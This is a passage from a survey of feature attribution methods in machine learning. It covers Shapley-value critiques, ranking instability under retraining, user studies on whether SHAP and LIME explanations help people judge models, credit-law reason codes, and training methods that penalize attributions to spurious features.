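Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function. In their version, v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the example above, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

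These corrected scores are never negative and always sum to 1, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They also don't solve the problem of recourse. For the person over 60 with low savings, either feature alone guarantees rejection, so both are relevant and score 1/2, but increasing savings alone would not reverse the decision.

Whether a word is relevant also depends on which outputs count as the same prediction. Suppose the sentiment model labels a review negative when its output is below 0.5. In "not good", the word "not" is enough for a negative label, because the output is 0.1 with "good" and 0.4 without it. The corrected scores are then 1 for "not" and 0 for "good". If the user instead cares about the probability itself and treats outputs within 0.2 of each other as the same, both words are necessary and each scores 1/2. Létoffé and colleagues let the user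 choose this tolerance.

Their software, nuSHAP, estimates the corrected scores by sampling. For complex models it cannot check every possible input, so it treats a set of features as sufficient if a sample of inputs contains no counterexample. If the sample is the training data and the features are continuous, few rows will match the input exactly, so a set may pass only because there are too few matching rows to provide a counterexample.

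Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. They report "essentially no correlation" between the two tools, but the average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers and 0 on images of handwritten digits. A low overlap shows that the tools measure different things, but someone who rejects the logical definition of relevance has no reason to prefer nuSHAP's ranking.

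The logical critique does not refute Shapley values as averages. In the two-feature example, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output for someone who does not know x₁. But the scores can mislead users who take a score of zero to mean that a feature did not matter.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Retraining a model can also change its explanations, even when the data and the accuracy stay the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated features can have all of the following properties:

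- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features, without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of scores.)

The proof is short. Suppose income and debt ratio are correlated, and income has the higher score in one trained model while debt ratio has the higher score in another. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable therefore contradicts the scores from one of the models. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step.

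The argument depends on the premise that retraining can reverse the order of two features. This is easy to accept for duplicate columns, because they contain the same data. More generally, if two features play the same role in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each should rank higher half the time.

In a dataset of breast tumours, perimeter and area have a correlation of 0.98. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models with different random seeds and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. The order of perimeter and area differed in 48% of comparisons between two models. Of all 435 pairs of features, 37% changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons. That figure fell to 23% when all the models used the same test set instead of different ones.

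Rankings become unstable when features are both correlated and similarly important. In loan data from LendingClub, a person's age and the length of their credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age contributes about three times as much to the predictions. The theorem's premise therefore fails for some correlated features. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

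The instability also affects permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows when the values of one feature are shuffled. On the tumour data, permutation importance produced even more unstable pairs than SHAP did. Sampling error is not the main cause. Recalculating KernelSHAP scores for one fixed neural network produced 11% unstable pairs, compared with 87% when the network was retrained.

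Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains perhaps 25 models, averages the importance scores, and reports a tie when the data do not clearly favour one feature. On artificial data with correlated features, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of disagreement from 16–19% to 3–4%. Very similar features need more models. For perimeter and area in the tumour data, the rate was still 30% with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but only 50 models had been trained, so every average of that size probably used the same 50.

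They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with several correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models on them. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43% would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. With DASH, every applicant got a consistent main reason, although in 12% of cases it was a tie between kinds of income.

However, an average over many models may not describe the one that rejects an applicant. That model may have relied mainly on salary even if the average shows a tie. Caraker and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone debugging a deployed model report that model's scores alongside the average and warn that the order of correlated features may change after retraining.

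## Whether the scores help people judge a model

LIME's designers hoped its scores would help people decide whether to trust a model. Researchers can test this by showing explanations to some people but not others and comparing how well the two groups judge the model. LIME's first trials were encouraging, but later studies with harder tasks mostly found small benefits or none.

### LIME's first trials with people

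Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose between two classifiers of messages about atheism and Christianity. One relied on header words such as "Posting". The researchers had trained the other after removing many of the words that would not help classify texts from other sources.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
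| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who compared only the test accuracies would have picked the worse classifier. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. They saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for at most six messages and with six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Each version of the trial had 100 workers. They were good at picking the better classifier with every type of explanation, and best with LIME and submodular pick. But every group saw explanations, so the trial does not show how well people would have done with only the messages and the predictions.

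In another trial, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, so it learned to call any animal in snow a wolf. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course first saw ten of its predictions without explanations. Two were wrong, because the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

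| Students who | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, although some of it may come from looking at the photographs a second time, since no comparison group did so without explanations. In both trials, the researchers also knew about the flaw in advance, and they had planted the snow themselves. Participants needed no special knowledge to see that something was wrong when a header word like "Posting" or a patch of snow appeared at the top of an explanation. The same is true of the trial in which workers improved a classifier by deleting words.

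### How data scientists read the plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts income from census data. Five used SHAP to explain an ensemble of boosted trees. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature and resembles the readable pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues.

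The exercise contained six common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so predicted income jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this, and on average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

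Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis in a plot of a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers. These figures combine SHAP and GAM users, but GAM users read the plots more accurately.

About half the participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment. More experienced participants were more cautious. The survey used standard tutorials. Better training might improve these results, but many people who use SHAP at work have probably had no more preparation.

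The labels on SHAP and LIME plots can be hard to read in some languages. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, ran text-recognition software on default plots in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian. The software misread 82% to 98% of the characters because the plots reversed the letter order or broke the connections between letters. A 2026 update of the plotting library fixed this for Arabic and Persian.

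### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the basic version, students studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In another version, students saw an input with the model's prediction and had to predict the output for a changed version of that input. Half of the model's predictions were wrong, so students could not succeed by working out the correct answer.

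LIME raised students' accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on a table of census data, from an average of about 71%. On film reviews it raised accuracy by 0.99 points, which is well within the range of chance. None of the other four explanation methods had a significant effect on either kind of data when both versions of the test were combined. The study was small, so the margins of error were about nine points for the table and ten for the reviews. The true benefit for the table could be anywhere from 2 to 20 points, and a moderate benefit for text is still possible. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

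*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how accurate an explanation has to be. The researchers showed 200 people irregular curves and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each. The supposed AI was a simple rule, written by the researchers, that looked for a peak or a valley in one short stretch of the curve. A heatmap marked that stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted it so that it covered only part of the stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more.

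| Overlap between heatmap and correct stretch | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Correct heatmaps helped, but the benefit had nearly disappeared at an overlap of 70%. Users of real attribution methods usually can't measure this overlap. The average of 69% also combines people who predicted very well with people who were close to guessing. Only 14 of the 51 participants with fully correct heatmaps could name the pattern that the AI used. The task was difficult by design, because the curves had no meaning that participants could draw on.

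Results look much better when people can recognize what they see. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) introduces a new method for images and reports a user study in which 43 participants tried to guess an image's class from the explanation. They guessed correctly in 89.7% of cases with the new method, 91.7% with Grad-CAM and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP for image regions. They still chose the new method as the best in 60.1% of trials. However, a correct guess doesn't show that a person has learned when the model will fail, because seeing a highlighted dog is enough to guess "dog".

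### Finding a flaw nobody has pointed out

People who check a model rarely know which flaw to look for. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. One of the models had learned to rely on the photographs' backgrounds.

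The maps highlighted the background, and most participants noticed that this was not what they had expected. The flawed model's median rating was 2 with gradients, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps may therefore have raised some doubts, but some participants still recommended the flawed model. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with median ratings of 1 or 2, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

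A larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added a group that saw no explanations. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious features. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how much a model relies on a concept the user specifies. The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely deploy".

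| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to a neutral 3, which might not stop a company from deploying it. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model.

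Part of the problem is that the maps themselves can mislead. Adebayo and colleagues added a text tag to photographs of dogs and trained one model that relied on the tag and another that ignored it. They compared each model's gradient maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the model that ignored it. An analyst who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a sound model relied on it. When the images contained no tag, the maps gave little sign that one model was flawed.

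None of the attribution methods reliably revealed that a model relied on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur. Flaws that arise in practice can be just as hard to see. The 2022 study cites a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which does not correspond to any one patch of the X-ray.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanation methods may detect spurious features that are not known in advance, and proposes a way to compare methods on this task. However, a method's explanations may differ between sound and flawed models without a human reader noticing. Adebayo and colleagues give narrower, more practical advice, which is that someone who already suspects a visible feature should compute attributions for inputs that contain it and for the class it favours.

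### Decisions with and without explanations

Explanations can also improve decisions for reasons unrelated to their content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deceptive texts with help from an AI. Participants did better when LIME highlighted words than when they had no explanation, but they also did better when the highlighted words were random. A comparison with no explanation is therefore not enough to show that people benefit from the scores.

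*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* used a task closer to real work. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from data on card payments, credit, income and maternal health. For each case they saw the model's risk score, decided whether the case was risky, and reported their confidence. In most conditions they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the highest Shapley values and a short sentence about them. The study tested eight ways of replacing missing features in the Shapley calculation and compared them against a condition with no explanation.

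None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy or sped up the slowest decisions, but several made people more confident. The odds of reporting a higher level of confidence were 58% higher with conditional Shapley values than without an explanation. The version that participants found clearest drew each missing feature independently from the data, as Quantitative Input Influence does. Common computational measures of explanation quality did not predict which explanations people would find clear.

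The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm, and five professionals are too few to show much about experts. Still, higher confidence without higher accuracy is a problem in fraud detection, because an analyst may follow a wrong score more readily. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 support the earlier doubts about attribution, although Baer and colleagues show that a correct explanation can help some people in a task where nothing else would help.

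### When two methods disagree

A user who runs both LIME and SHAP may get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in the other.

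Nearly all the interviewees thought the sizes of scores from different methods could not be compared. They looked instead at which features came first, in what order, and whether their scores were positive or negative. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position in both. Other measures compare the signs of the scores or the order of features that the user selects.

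The review "not good" shows why one measure of agreement isn't enough. LIME with its default kernel gives "not" −0.80 and "good" −0.30, while the Shapley values are −0.45 and +0.05. Feature agreement and rank agreement are perfect for the top two words, but the signs match only for "not", so a user who wants to know whether "good" raised the review's score gets opposite answers from the two methods.

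Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets with several kinds of model and found that the methods often disagreed for every kind of model and data. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

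LIME and SHAP sometimes disagree because they measure different things, and in those cases both explanations can be correct. The user should choose the one that fits the question, which requires knowing what each method measures. Most participants in the survey by Kaur and colleagues did not know this.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree more about them. Users would then not have to choose between methods, and agreement may mean that the model has become simpler near each input. But agreement could also falsely reassure users, since two methods can agree and both miss the feature that matters.

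### Professional use and legal duties

Despite these results, many professionals use attribution scores. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed used the scores to understand models and explain them to customers and managers. In credit and fraud detection, software can turn the highest scores into short statements called reason codes, such as "Age value of 70 is high." The fraud study used such codes to imitate what companies show for compliance. Adebayo and colleagues cite work in several medical specialties that used explanations to debug models that help with diagnosis. But scores for individual cases have clear limits for debugging. When Kaur and colleagues asked their 11 data scientists to suggest improvements to a model based on explanations of 20 errors, eight recognized that this would not work well.

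The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, does not require American lenders to use any particular method to select the principal reasons they must give rejected applicants. One method it accepts is to list the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Traditional credit scorecards add up the points for each factor, so these shortfalls are the same as interventional Shapley values with all applicants as the reference group. SHAP can be seen as extending this old practice to more complex models.

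European law is less specific about reasons. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a company cannot meet the GDPR's requirement for "meaningful information" just by handing over a complex formula. It must explain in understandable terms how it used the person's data. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how much different data would have changed the result. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also provides a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the main elements of the decision.

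None of these provisions calls for attribution scores. The court's suggestion points to a different kind of explanation, which a company can produce by running the model on changed data.

### The case for models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black boxes with post-hoc explanations. Hase and Bansal explain that people can understand an interpretable model's computations directly, while a post-hoc explanation may be a misleading approximation of what a model computes. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves noted that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. In a GAM, by contrast, each feature's score is the value of its curve, which the model adds to its output. The user does not have to choose a baseline, and the scores have no sampling error.

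Rudin's argument is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, where readable models often lose little or no accuracy. On the census data that Kaur and colleagues used, the GAM was right in 90.7% of test cases and the boosted trees in 90.4%. The pneumonia data gave a similar result. A lender or hospital with such data should at least try a readable model before it relies on SHAP to explain a complex one.

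Ribeiro and colleagues had already argued in 2016 that simple, interpretable models do not suit every task. A linear model with five to ten features may work for a medical risk score, but it cannot represent the meaning of a text. Images raise the same difficulty, because a single pixel means little by itself. Companies may also need to explain a model they already use or one that someone else built. Researchers have tried to make large language models themselves more interpretable.

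A readable model can also mislead its users. Kaur and colleagues found that GAM users understood their plots better than SHAP users and were more sceptical of the manipulated ones, but were no less willing to deploy the model. The paper also cites experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see a model's inner workings were sometimes more likely to follow its mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

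## Using the scores to change a model

Early work on attribution often described a plan for repairing models. A developer would use the scores to find a prediction that depends on the wrong feature, then remove that feature's influence so that the model works better on new data. This has worked in experiments where researchers already knew the fault and could mark exactly where it was. Elsewhere the results are mixed, partly because a model's attribution scores can improve without much change in how it makes predictions.

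### Deleting words

LIME's designers tried the simplest version of the plan on the newsgroups classifier that relied on header words such as "Posting". Ten crowd workers each saw LIME's explanations of ten messages, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The designers then retrained the classifier once for each worker, without the words that worker had marked, which gave ten new classifiers. Five workers examined each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and five more examined each of the 50, producing 250.

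Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work and removed about 200 words. Accuracy on web pages about religion rose, although the workers did not know the researchers would test the classifiers on web pages. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove, and 174 of the roughly 200 words were each chosen by at least half of them. When the researchers picked the messages at random instead of with submodular pick, workers deleted 157 words and the classifiers improved less.

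This is still one of the clearest successes for attribution, but the task suited the method. The faulty words were easy to recognize and easy to delete from the dataset. Researchers can't simply delete the same pixel from every X-ray, because it may show a hospital's label in one image and a lung in the next. The trial also does not show how much the scores added, because it had no group that chose words without LIME, for example from a list of the most common words in each class.

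### Penalizing the gradient

The penalty that Ross and colleagues built into training can treat the same feature differently in different examples, because an expert marks the irrelevant features in each one. Training minimizes

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual prediction error, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the network's predicted probability for that class. In the second term, Aₙ_d is 1 if the expert marked feature d in example n and 0 otherwise, so the term grows when the output is sensitive to a marked feature. The third term keeps the network's parameters θ small. The method does not reward large gradients on relevant features, because a confident network can have small gradients even for features that it rightly uses.

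Developers usually set a number such as λ₁ by checking accuracy on examples held out from training. That fails here because those examples contain the same spurious feature, so a network that uses it scores well on them. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size.

They tested the method on artificial images of 5 by 5 pixels. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could therefore use either rule to tell the classes apart, and without a penalty it always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it switched to the top row. This took marks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.

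For a more realistic test, they added a small grey square to a corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the square's shade depended on the digit, so every 3 had a square of shade 180 and every 7 had one of shade 80. In the test images, the shade was random. The network's test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% for the same network on the original digits. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the level for the original digits.

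### Searching for other rules

When nobody knows which features to mark, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of networks. The developer trains the first one normally, then marks the features in each example whose gradients are at least 67% of the largest. The developer then trains a second network with a penalty on these features and repeats the process, marking more features each time.

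On the coloured images, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than guessing, because no other rule was left. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already matched the accuracy for the original digits, but in later rounds some networks used the squares again. The procedure cannot choose among networks that do equally well on the training data for different reasons, so an expert has to look at their explanations and decide.

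### Corrections from users and penalties on other scores

Teso and Kersting made the correction interactive. Their system shows a user one prediction at a time with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the irrelevant features, and the system adds copies of the example with those features changed and the label kept the same. The marked features then predict the label less well. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applied interactive correction to images of plant leaves, some of them diseased. Networks trained normally relied on the nutrient solution behind the leaf and did poorly outside the laboratory.

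*Interpretations are useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) kept the penalty but changed the score. Its method, CDEP, uses contextual decomposition, which splits the network's output into a part due to a chosen group of features and a remainder. The penalty applies to the group's part. Because the score includes interactions within the group, a developer can, for example, stop a network from using single pixels while still allowing patterns of pixels. CDEP also needs less memory than the older penalty, which requires the gradient of a gradient.

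Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the cancerous ones did, so an ordinary network learned to treat patches as a sign that a lesion was benign. The researchers located the patches automatically by their colour. The table gives F1 scores for test images without patches. F1 combines the share of cancers that the network finds with the share of its cancer diagnoses that are correct.

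| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the images that contain patches | 0.59 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.61 |

CDEP did best, but leaving out the images with patches achieved more than half of its improvement. The gradient penalty may have done poorly partly because limited memory kept the researchers from trying many settings.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) used the same collection with a smaller network and reported accuracy for each type of image.

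| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| CDEP | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% |

Both penalties helped the networks classify benign lesions that had no patch, but made them miss many more cancers. The ordinary network may have found some of those cancers only because it treated any lesion without a patch as suspicious. Removing a spurious feature does not by itself give the network a better way to recognize the disease. Missing more cancers in exchange for fewer false alarms could be a bad trade for a screening tool.

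### Why a small gradient is not enough

The gradient penalty constrains the model's slope only at the training examples. Suppose a spurious feature x₂ is 0 in half the examples and 1 in the rest, and the model outputs 3x₂² − 2x₂³. The slope, 6x₂(1 − x₂), is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero too. But the output depends only on x₂, and rises from 0 to 1 as x₂ does.

Heo and colleagues proved a similar result for Gaussian processes, a family of models that fit smooth curves to data. Even if the slope for the spurious feature is zero at every training point, changing the feature still changes the output unless the model is very smooth overall. Developers can make a network smoother, but this also makes it harder for it to learn from the relevant features. On the plant images, the network trained with the gradient penalty used the leaf, but only a small part of it.

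Heo and colleagues therefore changed the marked features during training and required the prediction to stay correct. The loss for one example is

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + m ⊙ ε), y)

Here ℓ is the prediction error, m is 1 for marked features and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The maximum runs over all changes ε up to a chosen size. This method needs the expert's marks but no attribution scores.

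Training that changes the marked features has trouble when there are many of them, because it cannot cover every combination of changes. In one linear example, D spurious features all equal the label, and a single relevant feature equals the label plus some noise. When training uses random changes, the relevant feature gets a weight of K / (K + D), where K is larger when the noise is smaller. With K = 10, the weight is 0.5 for 10 spurious features and 0.1 for 90.

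The two approaches worked best together in a harder version of the digit task, where a coloured area that revealed the label filled half of each image. Average accuracy was 15.1% with ordinary training, 72.5% with the gradient penalty, 68.1% with the best method based on changed features, and 96.9% with a combination of the two approaches. The scores were therefore useful as part of the training signal.

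### When only the penalized score changes

A network may also satisfy a penalty by changing the attribution score and little else. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a transformer to classify film reviews in which people had marked the words that justified each label. They penalised the network when its attribution scores disagreed with these marks, then checked whether other attribution scores, which the penalty did not use, also agreed with the marks.

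One penalty used attention in the top layer, the weights that determine how much the network draws on each word there. The other used attention rollout, which combines these weights across all layers, and the researchers enforced this penalty strictly. The table shows the probability, in percent, that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so 50 is chance.

| Score | No penalty | Penalty on top-layer attention | Strict penalty on attention rollout |
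|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient times input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

(ALTI and DecompX are methods designed for transformers that trace each word's influence through the layers.)

The penalty on top-layer attention greatly improved the top-layer attention score, raised the ALTI score a little, and left the other scores almost unchanged. A network can satisfy this penalty by adjusting the last layer, after the earlier layers have combined information from all the words. Someone who checked only the penalized score would wrongly conclude that the network now relied on the marked words.

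The strict penalty on attention rollout changed every score, but the network did worse on new kinds of text. Average F1 fell from 91.0 to 89.6 on a separate set of film reviews and from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp business reviews. The penalty on top-layer attention raised F1 to 93.1 and 95.1, partly by avoiding occasional very poor training runs. In general, networks whose scores agreed better with the human marks were not more accurate on new text.

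Ferreira and colleagues tested only one type of network on one task. Their marks also showed which words people found relevant, not which features were spurious, so a strict penalty may have removed useful context. But networks can also avoid other kinds of penalty. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, from 2026, found in experiments that when training penalizes one direction in a network's internal activity, the network rebuilds the spurious feature in another direction.

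### Maps and accuracy on chest X-rays

If the plan for repairing models is right, a network with a better map should also do better on new data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this on chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. For detecting an enlarged heart, they combined images from two sources so that most of the sick patients in the training data came from one source and most of the healthy patients from the other, then reversed this in the test data. For pneumonia, they did the same with two directions from which X-rays are taken, instead of two sources.

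They also defined the region of each image that the network should use. For pneumonia this was a box around the affected area, and for enlarged hearts it was a circle that excluded the edges. The table gives the AUC on test images and the overlap between the region and the pixels with the largest gradients, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
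|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask, another gradient penalty | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Pixels outside the region shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

ActDiff trains the network to have similar internal activity for the full image and for a version with the pixels outside the region shuffled. It gave the best predictions for pneumonia, but its maps matched the region slightly less well than the ordinary network's. GradMask had the best pneumonia maps, but its predictions were no better than chance. For hearts, shuffling the outside pixels alone gave the highest average AUC without improving the maps, though the results varied a lot between runs.

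Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor predictions may not always be confined to one part of the image. Differences between X-ray machines, for instance, can affect the whole image, including the region the network is supposed to use. They now doubt that maps can show whether a network has learned spurious features. Their datasets were small and the reversal was extreme, so the link between maps and accuracy could be stronger in other settings.

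### Penalizing the gradient around each example

R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons", extends the gradient penalty to the area around each training example. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, define the loss as

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

where ∇f is the gradient and the maximum runs over all changes ξ to the marked features that are smaller than ε. In the earlier example, the slope of 3x₂² − 2x₂³ is zero at 0 and 1 but reaches 1.5 halfway between them. R4 would penalize this model, while the original method would not.

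Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation for most networks, so three versions approximate it. One tries random changes and another follows gradients to search for the worst change, but both can miss the true maximum. The third calculates an upper limit on the maximum. If that limit is small, changing the marked features within the chosen range is guaranteed to have little effect on the output.

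Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 on six datasets. The table shows accuracy on the group of examples each network handled worst, such as benign lesions without a patch. The R4 column is for the version with an upper limit, and the combined method is from Heo and colleagues.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Combined method | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with grey squares | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 94.7% |
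| Skin images with added squares | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 78.1% |
| Skin lesions with patches | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| Plant leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 82.3% |

In another dataset, every positive training review of a film began with the word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". Each test review contained one of the two words, chosen at random. Accuracy on the worst group was 0.1% with ordinary training, 64.7% with the gradient penalty and 83.0% with the version of R4 that follows gradients. On a set of everyday photographs, the same version reduced the network's sensitivity to spurious regions without lowering its accuracy.

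These are large gains, but no version was best in every test. The version that tries random changes reached 78.2% on the skin lesions with patches, well above the other two. On plants it reached only 66.5%, below the combined method, and its results varied widely between runs.

R4 can work with marks on just 20% of the training examples, and the quality of the marks matters more than their number. Marking too large an area did the most damage, because it discouraged the network from using relevant features, while marking too small an area had little effect. Ghitu and colleagues therefore advise making fewer marks with more care.

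Most of the older methods include a general penalty on large parameters, like the last term in the loss of Ross and colleagues. When Ghitu and colleagues kept this penalty fixed and removed more and more of the marks, accuracy hardly changed. They suspect that the penalty produced much of the effect previously credited to the explanations, or at least that the older methods depend on it. The version of R4 with an upper limit does not use this penalty.

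### Finding, training and choosing

The experiments bear on three separate claims: that scores help people find a fault, that they work as a training signal, and that they show which change to a model will succeed.

People can use the scores to find a fault if the model relies on a visible feature that they recognize as irrelevant, like the header words. But the scores may not reveal this reliance. Ross and colleagues gave a network measurements of both flowers and tumours. Removing the flower measurements lowered its accuracy from 92% to 81%, which shows that it relied on them. Gradients revealed this, but the only important feature LIME listed was a tumour measurement.

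A spurious feature can also cause an error by being absent. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows and added a red square to the training photographs of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep but could not highlight the square, because it was not in the picture. The researchers then identified the training images that most influenced the prediction, computed which pixels gave those images their influence, and found that the pixels were in the red square.

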